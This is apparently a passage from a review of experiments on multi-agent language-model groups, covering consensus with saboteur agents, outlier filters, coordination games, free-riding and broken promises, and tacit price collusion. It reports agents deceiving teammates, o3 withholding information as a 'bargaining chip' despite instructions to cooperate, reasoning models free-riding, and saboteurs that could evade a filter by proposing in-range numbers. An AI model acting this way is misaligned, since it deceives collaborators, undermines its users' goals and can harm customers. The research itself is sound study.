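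Warning the agents about saboteurs also made agreement rarer and slower, even though no saboteurs were present. (A saboteur is an agent with secret instructions to prevent agreement, which computer scientists call a Byzantine agent.) Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it, and runs with the warning took about twice as long. However, the prompt without the warning also included an assurance that everyone was honest and cooperative, and it used the word "cooperative" instead of "Byzantine" to describe the game. The 16-point gap is therefore the difference between a warning and a reassurance. A prompt that doesn't mention saboteurs or honesty might give a result somewhere in between.

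Real saboteurs did far more damage. Berdoz and colleagues added one to four of them to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, and even one made agreement collapse. The saboteurs mostly caused timeouts and seldom steered the group to an invalid result. One saboteur can't keep the game going with its vote alone, because six of the nine votes are enough to stop. It must have prevented agreement through its proposals and arguments, or through the suspicion that the warning had already created. With four saboteurs voting to continue, the game stops only if all eight honest agents vote to stop.

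### Filtering out extreme proposals

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, June 2026) responds with a remedy from older research on networks of unreliable computers. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, software sorts them and removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest.

Suppose five honest agents propose 16, 20, 21, 26 and 27, and two saboteurs propose 1 and 49. With *f* = 2, the filter removes 1, 16, 27 and 49 and leaves 20, 21 and 26, narrowing the range of the proposals from 48 to 6. If the saboteurs had instead proposed 48 and 49, the filter would have left 21, 26 and 27.

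In both cases, the remaining numbers lie within the range of the honest proposals, as they always do when *f* is at least the number of saboteurs. A number above every honest proposal could remain only if the filter had removed *f* others at least as high, which would take *f* + 1 saboteurs.

Anand and Pappas tested the filter on 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Their game is simpler than the original. Agents see only the numbers from the previous round, give no reasons and don't vote, and the game lasts a fixed number of rounds. Success is also easier, because the honest agents only have to hold the same number at the end, even if none of them started with it. In the example, agents who average 20, 21 and 26 and round the result all end on 22, which Anand and Pappas would count as valid but Berdoz and colleagues would not.

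With two saboteurs, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100%, and with four it raised it from 30% to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs. Other unfiltered batches with two saboteurs at the same temperature, some with a different number of rounds, succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. The filter's advantage is still too large and consistent to be luck.

The filter's benefit is less certain when every agent is honest. With *f* = 6 and no saboteurs, success rose from 60% to 100%, but with ten runs each, chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. If the gain is real, it is because removing 12 of the 15 numbers leaves each agent with at most three, all from the middle of the range, so the software has already removed most of the disagreement.

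The saboteurs were easy to filter out because they were instructed to push towards the extremes and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

In a group of three, a filter with *f* = 1 leaves only the median. In a contest, that can remove the most useful proposal, since the member with the extreme number may be the only one who has worked out what the other groups will do. An experimenter who uses a filter should at least let the members read the reasons given for the numbers it removes.

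### Reaching a hidden total without talking

Members can also have trouble coordinating when they need to choose different numbers. In the hidden-sum game, each player names a number, and the total must match a secret target. Players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some versions, by how much.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, gave four models the same games that groups of 2 to 17 people had played in an earlier experiment. Each game lasted at most 15 rounds. These are the percentages of games solved when players learned the exact size of the error and the prompt told the models to think step by step:

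| Players | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100.0 | 72.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the models generally did worse than people, but the two DeepSeek models were competitive with people in all but the largest groups. When players learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 solved every game with 4 to 7 players, while people solved 48%. Telling players the exact error improved people's results but often made the models' results worse.

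The reason seems to be that agents correct too much. Suppose three members each name 20 and the target is 90. They learn that the total, 60, is too low by 30. If each of them adds 30, the total rises to 150, which is too high by 60. If each then subtracts 60, they all hit the lower limit of 0, and the next correction takes them to the upper limit of 50, so the total is 150 again. They could have reached the target in one step if each had added 10, or if one had added 30 while the other two stayed at 20.

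If *n* members each correct the whole error, the error changes sign and its size is multiplied by *n* − 1. Two players keep alternating between the same two totals, while larger groups swing more widely each round until they hit the limits. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to react alike.

On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error each round, and groups of agents about 139%. At those rates, an error of 100 would shrink to 23 and then 5 for people. Agents would overshoot, leaving an error of 39 in the other direction and then 15 in the original one. Both groups would eventually bring the error close to zero, but the agents would take longer. If a group corrects by more than 200%, its error grows each round.

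In the largest groups, 19% of human players also kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model player ever did this. People improved over successive games, while most models didn't.

To test whether keeping the same number helps, Maini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with rewards for sensibly keeping its number. The untrained model almost never kept its number, and by the end of training it almost always did. Versions from partway through training often solved the most games, which makes sense because a group in which nobody changes their number can't correct an error. Prompting small groups of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 to develop a consistent role, and to react less if the others react too much, had no reliable effect.

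A group that submits the mean of its members' numbers can fail in the same way. Suppose a group's three members have all named 30, and each decides the group should submit 20. A member who expects the others to stay at 30 will name 0, since 0, 30 and 30 average 20. If all three do this, the group submits 0. Letting members talk before they choose should prevent this, provided they discuss who will change their number and not only what the group should submit.

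### What changes as groups grow

Larger groups did worse in both Berdoz and colleagues' game and the hidden-sum game. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measured the decline in the hidden-sum game with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents that weren't told the group size. Each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were a little over a third of those for a group of 3.

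When success requires every member to agree, the success rate inevitably falls somewhat as the group grows. If each member independently agrees 95% of the time, a group of 4 will reach agreement 81% of the time, but a group of 16 only 44%. A lower rate in a larger group therefore doesn't mean that its members are worse at cooperating.

The success rate of Berdoz and colleagues' groups fell much less with size than this reasoning predicts. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time. If the members had been independent, groups of sixteen would have succeeded about 5% of the time, but they succeeded 33.3% of the time. The members weren't independent because they followed one another, and the two models had very different success rates to begin with.

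*How much agents follow one another* is the subject of *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024). Their agents choose between two options with nothing to recommend either. One agent at a time reads a list of everybody else's choices and picks again. For most models, the chance of picking option A closely follows the formula

½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*))

where *m* is the share of agents on A minus the share on B, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If 60% are on A, *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks A about 60% of the time, which merely reproduces the existing split. With β = 3, it picks A 77% of the time, so the majority grows until everyone has joined it.

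For most models, β fell as the list got longer, and groups above a certain size could no longer agree in a reasonable time. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, but the pattern suggests that better models can agree in larger groups.

A group's size can also affect what it agrees on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in random pairs and choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, so only 1,365 different memories were possible. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate very large groups with little compute.

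Almost all the groups agreed, whatever their size, so large groups don't always fail to agree. But the result became more predictable as the groups grew. GPT-4o started out neutral between "White" and "African". Among the groups that agreed, the share that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% in groups of 3 to 72.0% in groups of 10, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000.

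Luck in the first few meetings often decides which word wins in a small group. In a large group that luck averages out, and the result depends on a slight difference in how readily agents adopt each word after hearing it. Interaction can strengthen a preference the agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

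Flint and colleagues didn't test numbers, but copies of a model could easily share a preference for certain numbers too. A DeepSeek agent in the hidden-sum game noted that it had opened all nine previous games with 25, then did so again in the tenth. Experimenters should record the number that groups of each size settle on. If large groups keep ending on 25 whatever numbers their members start with, their frequent agreement isn't evidence that the members are responding to each other.

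### Results from stronger models

Nobody seems to have rerun Berdoz and colleagues' game with today's strongest models, but results on related tasks suggest that its low success rate is due more to the use of small models than to a limit of language models in general. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on either 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 67%. However, agreeing on one of two values is much easier than agreeing on one of 51. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did much worse in larger groups, solving 85% of these small networks but almost none with 100 agents.

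Newer small models also do well at some kinds of agreement. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed agents from up to five model families, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, in groups of 9 to 25. The groups had to elect a leader or vote members out one by one, and no agent gained from any particular result. The groups succeeded 96% of the time when agents didn't know which family the others belonged to, and 81% when they did.

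When agents could see the model family names, they agreed more with those who shared their label. This also happened when the researchers shuffled the names, which gave many agents a false label, and when colours replaced the names. The labels therefore caused the split, not similarities between the models. Experimenters who mix models within a group to test whether agreement comes from teamwork or from the agents being copies of one model should hide the model names from the agents.

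Agents can also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of agents with 45 groups of people in which everyone had spoken. All members gave the same final answer in 51.1% of the human groups, 85.2% of the groups on a chat model and 95.6% of those on a reasoning model. The two-thirds game, like a reasoning task, gives agents arguments to converge on, whereas the random numbers in Berdoz and colleagues' game do not. Agreement may therefore come more easily in the two-thirds game, at least while members share a prize.

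### How to report agreement

A success rate is hard to interpret unless the experimenter defines success. Suppose three members start at 10, 20 and 45. If they all end on 20, which one of them started with, they have reached valid agreement. If they all end on 25, which none of them started with, they agree, but not validly. If two end on 20 and the third stays at 45, two thirds of them can still vote to stop, which ends the game without agreement. An experimenter should report these outcomes separately, along with timeouts.

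In a contest, validity (whether the final number is one that a member started with) is worth recording but shouldn't be required, because members who pool different facts may correctly end on a new number.

The measured agreement rate also depends on whether silent members are counted. The human groups in the reasoning task agreed 24.0% of the time when the researchers counted the last known answers of members who never posted a message, and 57.0% of the time when the researchers excluded them.

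If agents see only some of the others, the experimenter has to check for agreement across the whole group. Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, arranged 50 agents in a ring and had them estimate a time of day, using only their neighbours' estimates. With GPT-5 mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours gave similar times in all 20 runs, but the estimates around the ring covered the entire clock. Each agent had earlier times on one side and later times on the other, so their average gave it no reason to change its estimate. When the researchers rewired the connections at random, the whole group agreed in all 25 of their main comparison runs. Ordinary numbers don't wrap around like a clock, so agents in a ring would eventually agree through repeated averaging, but it could take many rounds.

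Average speed can mislead if it covers only the games that were solved. In the hidden-sum games with 4 to 7 players and exact feedback, Gemini 2.0 Flash without step-by-step reasoning needed 2 rounds on average when it succeeded, while people needed 6.6. But Gemini solved just 28% of those games, and people solved 64%. In their main comparison, Maini and colleagues count each failure as 15 rounds, which takes failures into account but treats a group that never agrees like one that agrees in the last round. The share of groups that have agreed by round 5, 10, 20 and so on shows both how quickly groups agree and how many do.

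Groups can also lose agreement after reaching it. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) compared groups on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Groups on the 14-billion-parameter model could reach agreement but repeatedly left it, while groups on the 32-billion-parameter model barely moved once they agreed. A group that agreed in round 8 but not in the last round would fail a game of fixed length, though it might have succeeded if the agents could vote to stop. The experimenter should report both when a group first agrees and whether the agreement lasts.

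Finally, every rate needs a margin of error. If 15 of 25 runs succeed, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Berdoz and colleagues use, gives a plausible range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 25, the range is about 41% to 77%. With the same rate over 100 runs, it narrows to 50% to 69%. The formula also gives sensible results when every run succeeds or every run fails. For 25 successes in 25 runs, the range is 87% to 100%, and for no successes in 25 runs it is 0% to 13%.

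Comparing two prompts takes more runs than most of these experiments used for each setting. An experimenter needs about 125 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Only runs that start afresh count towards that total. Pooling runs from different models increases the count, but the combined rate may not describe any of them. For example, two models that succeeded 67.4% and 15.8% of the time had an overall rate of 41.6%.

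## Detecting free-riding inside the group

A group can agree on a number quickly even when one member leaves the work to the others. To find that member in the contribution game, or in the extraction game with a private chore, the experimenter records in each round how much every member promised in the discussion, gave privately, and received.

### Promises, gifts and earnings

The first measure compares a member's words with its choice:

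gap = amount promised − amount given

A positive gap means the member gave less than it promised. The prompt should require the promise to be a number, because nobody can compare "I'll do my part" with a gift of four tokens.

Suppose three members with ten tokens each play the version of the contribution game that doesn't harm rivals. Each token given adds 0.5 points to every member's score. In both rounds below, each member promises to give 6 tokens.

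| Round | Member | Promise | Gift | Gap | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C, each | 6 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 2 | B and C, each | 6 | 9 | −3 | 10 |

The group gives 18 tokens and earns 39 points in both rounds. The average gap is also 0 in both, because the extra tokens from B and C in the second round cancel out the ones A held back. An experimenter who looks only at group totals or averages will miss that A earned 6 more points in the second round than in the first, while B and C each earned 3 fewer.

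The gap, too, can miss free-riding. If A had promised nothing and given nothing, its gap would be 0, but it would still have benefited from its teammates' gifts. A second measure, the shortfall, detects this case. It is the teammates' average gift minus the member's own, which is 9 for A in round 2. If nobody gives anything, the shortfall is 0 for everyone, so it doesn't wrongly flag anyone when there is no gain to share.

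### How agents treat their promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine models broke a promise in a one-round public goods game. Each player had five tokens, and in the three-player game each token given returned 0.5 to every player, as in the example. The model read the promise assigned to it and what the others had promised, then chose how many tokens to give. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B each gave less than promised in 83% of cases, the highest rate possible because one in six assigned promises was to give nothing and so couldn't be broken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42% of its promises, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

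These rates are weak evidence of what the models would do unprompted. The experimenters wrote the promises, and the rules ended with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", so a model that gave nothing was following its instructions. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises in six games, and for most models the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Experimenters who search the agents' reasoning for admissions will therefore miss most of the cases they could find by subtracting what each agent gave from what it promised.

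*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents made their own promises. In each of ten rounds, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the others and then chose privately. In the public goods game, groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly every promise in the first round, but only 1% and 8%, respectively, near the end. Llama 4 Maverick broke 83% to 91% of its promises throughout.

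Agents can close the gap between what they announce and what they do by promising less, without cooperating more. This happened in another of the six games, in which five diners split a bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all of them do better if everyone orders the cheap one. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they ordered the expensive dish throughout. At first they announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive one. Their rate of broken promises fell from about 90% to 0, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale.

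Groups of Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They broke 98% of their promises this way and earned more than the groups of GPT agents. A test for free-riding therefore needs to record the sign of the gap between the announced and actual choice as well as the number of broken promises, because the sign shows whether a broken promise hurt or helped the group.

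Earnings show which agents lose out when others break a promise. In the diners' game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish after the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one.

Discussing free-riding may not stop it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compares agents prompted to be honest with agents prompted to be deceptive. In a repeated two-player game, honest agents could stop helping a partner who had lied to them, and deception died out. In a public goods game, they couldn't exclude the liar from the shared benefit, so free-riding remained advantageous.

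### Reasoning models in a public goods game

The best-known evidence of free-riding by language models comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven agents played 15 rounds without communicating. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.

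In one of the two groups, members could also reward and punish one another. Either action cost the sender 1 token. A reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a punishment took away 3. The prompt explained the rules but suggested no goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted contributing 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The human figures come from the 2006 experiment they adapted.

| Players | Average gift (of 20) | Free-riding (%) | Chose the group with punishment (%) |
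|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | not reported | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which all gave less than the four ordinary models. One o1-mini agent explained that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and that it could maximise its own payoff by giving 0. This is free-riding in the full sense because the agent understood the rules, expected the others to give and kept its tokens for that reason.

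It is still too simple to say that reasoning makes models selfish, because o3-mini always gave more than 5 tokens at medium effort, and its average gift rose with each increase in effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. The table shows that some reasoning models have behaved selfishly, but all these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

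The comparison with people also needs care, because their 92.9% comes from the last rounds, after they had learned from experience, while the models' figures are averages over all 15 rounds. People also punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished.

Punishment can lower earnings enough to hide the benefit of giving. Agents on o3-mini at high effort gave 12.6 tokens on average but ended with only 37 a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had given anything. Punishments probably caused the loss. Experimenters should therefore record earnings both before and after punishment.

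The option to switch groups also changes how tempting it is to free-ride, because the return on a token depends on group size. A token returns 0.23 to the giver when all seven agents share a group and 0.8 when only two do. By the formula, a lone member would get back 1.6 and profit from giving. A gift of 10 tokens is therefore a larger sacrifice in a group of seven than in a group of two.

Testing only one round would also have been misleading. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in a ten-round public goods game with four players. In the first round, eight of the eleven models gave about as much as people do. People usually give less as the rounds go by, and no model matched what people give in the last round.

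### Equal shares as a default

Giving a fair share can be as hard to interpret as giving nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which six players had to reach a shared target of 120 units over ten rounds. Each player started with 40 units and gave 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability that the experimenters set in advance.

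An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If the group meets the target this way, each player keeps 20 units whatever the risk. If nobody contributes, each player keeps on average 4 units at a risk of 90%, 20 at 50% and 36 at 10%. Meeting the target therefore leaves players better off on average only when the risk is above 50%. With no risk, contributions are lost without protecting anyone.

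Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, none of which is among the strongest current models. In groups of identical copies, every model gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero, except Grok, which gave far more. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but the other four gave 18 to 37 units. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules met the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

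The 90% condition alone can't show whether agents are cooperating. Agents in that condition shared the burden fairly and saved the group from disaster, but they would have given the same amount where giving cost the group money or achieved nothing. Cooperating means giving something up because it helps others, and that can't be the reason for a gift that stays the same when it no longer helps. The agents were following a default, which was probably to divide the target by the number of players and rounds.

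Fear of losing everything could explain why agents contribute equal shares at a 10% risk, but not why they contribute at zero risk. Unclear instructions explain some of the zero-risk contributions. The original prompt included the statement that the group "must" reach the target but didn't state the player's goal. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones made little difference. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while Grok still contributed 36.7. With that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions varied with the risk, from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

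The experimenters also grouped one agent with five scripted partners. When the partners always gave 0, the group could not reach the target, and when they always gave 4, the group reached it without the agent's help. The best choice in both cases was to give nothing, but no model consistently did so. Agents played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the perfect choice was also the fair share.

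An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may sensibly give something at first, so its contributions once the outcome is certain are better evidence. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen3-235B gave 12.1 units after the target became unreachable, and Grok gave 11.1. The other three models gave almost nothing from that point on. The agents had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic mistakes may account for some of the waste. Partners affected how much most of the models gave overall, but the risk had little effect.

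An agent's default behavior can also look like free-riding. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents missed their target in 19 of 30 games, while groups made up only of Gemini agents never missed it. Qwen's choice seems to have depended on the round number rather than on the chance to free-ride. It skipped the last round just as often when its contribution was needed as when it wasn't, and groups of six Qwen agents almost always failed because nearly all of them skipped that round.

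### Help that costs nothing

Free-riders withhold help to avoid giving something up, so an agent that doesn't help even when helping takes nothing from it must have another reason. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, April 2026) describes a test of this kind. Ten agents running on the same model held different pieces of information, and each had tasks that required four pieces. Agents could ask one another for pieces and send copies without giving anything up, and they were instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

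A simple program that always asked, always answered and always submitted its finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many, o3-mini agents 50%, and agents using the more capable o3 only 17%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, agents only had to answer them, so a low score pointed to unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, agents only had to ask and submit, so a low score pointed to incompetence. These are the percentages of the program's result:

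| Model | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but bad at asking for what it needed and at submitting its work. o3 could do both but didn't pass on enough information. Its private notes suggest that this was partly deliberate, since 39% of them mentioned withholding or bargaining, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes. o3 seems to have bargained over information even though the agents shared a task, which hurt the group and gained o3 nothing.

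Unwillingness alone doesn't explain the result for o3-mini. When requests weren't automated, it answered about 95% of them and completed far more tasks than when software sent them. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle, or it may have treated them differently from requests from another agent.

Two further changes tested whether an agent had misunderstood its instructions or lacked a motive to cooperate. One told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit immediately. The other gave the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared. For o3, the explicit instructions raised completed tasks from 34 to about 63, and the bonus raised them to about 100. GPT-5-mini gained more from the instructions (from 79 to about 157) than from the bonus (about 137), so much of its apparent unwillingness to cooperate was probably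 uncertainty about how to do it.

The same approach works in a contribution game when an agent gives little. The experimenter changes one thing at a time and watches the gift:

| Possible reason for a small gift | What to change | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Make giving free | Gives much more |
| Misread instructions | State the goal and the steps, with the same payoffs | Gives more |
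| Incompetence | Let software do the arithmetic and submit the choice | Gives more |
| A fixed default | Change what a gift achieves | Gives the same |

Asking agents about the payoffs is a weaker check than it seems, because their answers may not match what they do. Three of the models Huynh and colleagues tested mostly answered correctly when asked which of two plans would earn more, and they changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept giving the same amount. The order of the options can also affect what agents do. In another game, one of the models Bin Tareaf tested cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order.

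### A reward that makes effort pay

If free-riding pays, a designer can change the payoffs. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, presented a scheme of this kind at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Three models answer a question one after another. Each sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones, and the last answer counts as the group's. Each agent's reward is

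−*cost* + (*ρ*/*n*) × *C* − *penalty* + *γ* × (*c*/*B*) × *C*

Here *cost* is what the agent spends on its answer, *c* is that answer's score, *C* is the score of the group's final answer, *B* is the score the group has to reach, and *n* is the number of agents. Every agent receives the penalty if *C* is below *B*. The designer chooses the size of the penalty and the two weights, *ρ* and *γ*.

The last agent's answer is the group's final answer. Suppose that improving it by one point takes computing that reduces the agent's payoff by 2. With three agents and *ρ* = 3, the agent's share of the improvement is only 1, so a selfish agent leaves the answer as it is. With *ρ* = 9, its share is 3, so it gains by improving the answer. The proof requires *ρ* to be larger than *n* times the largest such reduction for one more point, so here it must exceed 6. Earlier agents affect the final score only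 through the agents that follow, so the term with *γ* also rewards them for the quality of their own answers. Under these conditions the game has one equilibrium, in which the group reaches its required score.

The scheme is a reasonable way to get selfish agents to work. But it removes the temptation to free-ride, as does a prize for the group that contributes most, so a test that uses this scheme can't show whether the agents would free-ride if tempted.

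The proof assumes that every agent's score is above zero, since a language model always writes something. An earlier version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that the equilibrium depends on this and that a rational person might make no effort at all. The conclusion that everyone contributes therefore follows partly from this assumption. The proof also assumes that a better answer always takes the agent more effort, but an agent that sees a good answer can copy it and earn a high score for very little work. Rewarding each agent for its improvement on the previous answer would remove the incentive to copy, but it would also give the last agent little reason to preserve an answer that was already right.

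For each model, Liang and colleagues used the reward to train a small controller that guides how the model writes its answer. On school mathematics problems, groups with the scheme answered 93% to 96% correctly, compared with 74% to 79% for groups without it. On a broad test of knowledge, the scheme added 1 to 12 percentage points. Models using the scheme also processed less text than those using the other methods of collaboration in the comparison.

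Those gains are useful, but they don't show that free-riding fell, because nobody measured how much effort each member held back. Working alone, Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models on the mathematics problems, scored 89%, and 92% with a few worked examples. The untrained groups scored lower, so much of the improvement was recovering accuracy they had lost by working in sequence. Poor coordination could have caused that loss as easily as free-riding. A direct test would remove one member's answer at a time and measure how much the final score drops.

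### Adding rival groups

In all these experiments, members choose individually, and their group doesn't compete against another. Agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment could choose between two groups, but they could switch every round, and neither group gained from beating the other.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) comes closer, with two factions of three agents and a score that includes free-riding within each faction. However, both factions pay into one pool, which grows by half and is split equally among all six agents. Each unit an agent contributes returns 0.75 to its own faction and 0.75 to the other, so its faction loses 0.25. A member who keeps its money therefore helps its faction as well as itself.

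In the extraction game with a private chore, by contrast, a member who shirks hurts its own group. The earlier chore costs a member 60 points and brings the group 90. If a group of three earns 900 points from its number and all three members pay for the chore, each ends with 330. If one promises to pay and doesn't, it ends with 360 and its teammates with 300, the same as if nobody had paid.

The experimenter can then add rivals without changing any payoff. Against two programs that always name 30, a group that names *x* earns *x* × (60 − *x*). The experimenter would give some groups only this formula and tell others that it comes from two rivals who have each named 30. If members break fewer promises in the second version, the mention of rivals has changed their behaviour, either because they favour their own group or because the story makes teamwork seem expected. If only the group total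 rises, the experimenter can check the record of each member's gift to see whether the free-rider has started to give.

A binding number would also give teammates leverage that they lack in the public goods games. If the number must be unanimous, a member who has seen a teammate skip the chore can refuse to agree until the teammate promises to do it next time. Carrying out the threat would hurt the whole group, including the member who made it, especially if rivals gained from the delay. Free-riding might therefore be safer in a group with rivals, because teammates have more to lose from a standoff, but none of these experiments can test that.

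## Telling loyalty to the group from concern for everyone

A member who pays for the chore has put its group ahead of itself, but it may or may not care about the other groups. The number its group submits in the extraction game is better evidence of that. A simple loyalty score turns the number into a measure:

loyalty score = (group number − 20) / 10

A group scores 0 if it names 20, the joint optimum for all three groups. It scores 1 if it names 30, the equilibrium, and 2 if it names 40, its best reply when both rivals name 20.

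The score is hard to interpret without the rivals' numbers. A group that cares only about its own points submits 40 when both rivals submit 20, and 30 when both submit 30, so its score falls from 2 to 1 although its aims haven't changed. A group that values everyone's points equally submits 20 when both rivals submit 20, but 0 when both submit 30, because the rivals' numbers already add up to 60, the total that is best for everyone. The clearest test therefore fixes both rivals at 20.

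A group that scores above 2 is then not trying to earn the most for its members. For example, a group that names 50 instead of 40 gives up 100 points and lowers its rivals' combined total by 400. Its lead over each rival grows from 800 to 900, so it may want to win by more or want them to lose.

A low score can have several causes. The group may care about its rivals' points or fear that they will retaliate in later rounds. If the groups are firms, they may also be colluding against customers. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output and production is free. When three firms each cut output from 30 to 20, the price rises from 30 to 60 and their combined profit rises by 900, from 2,700 to 3,600. The customers' benefit, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls by 2,250, from 4,050 to 1,800.

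If the customers count too, the best total is 120, or 40 per firm. Concern for everyone therefore gives a score of 0 in the game about a lake and 2 in the same game about a market.

### Restraint in markets

Researchers who study language models in markets disagree about what to call this restraint. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, call it cooperation. Deshpande and Jacobson call it tacit collusion. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

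Yao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play two firms that each chose how much to produce over several rounds. The equilibrium was 5 units each, but their combined earnings were highest at 3.75 each. Both started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75.

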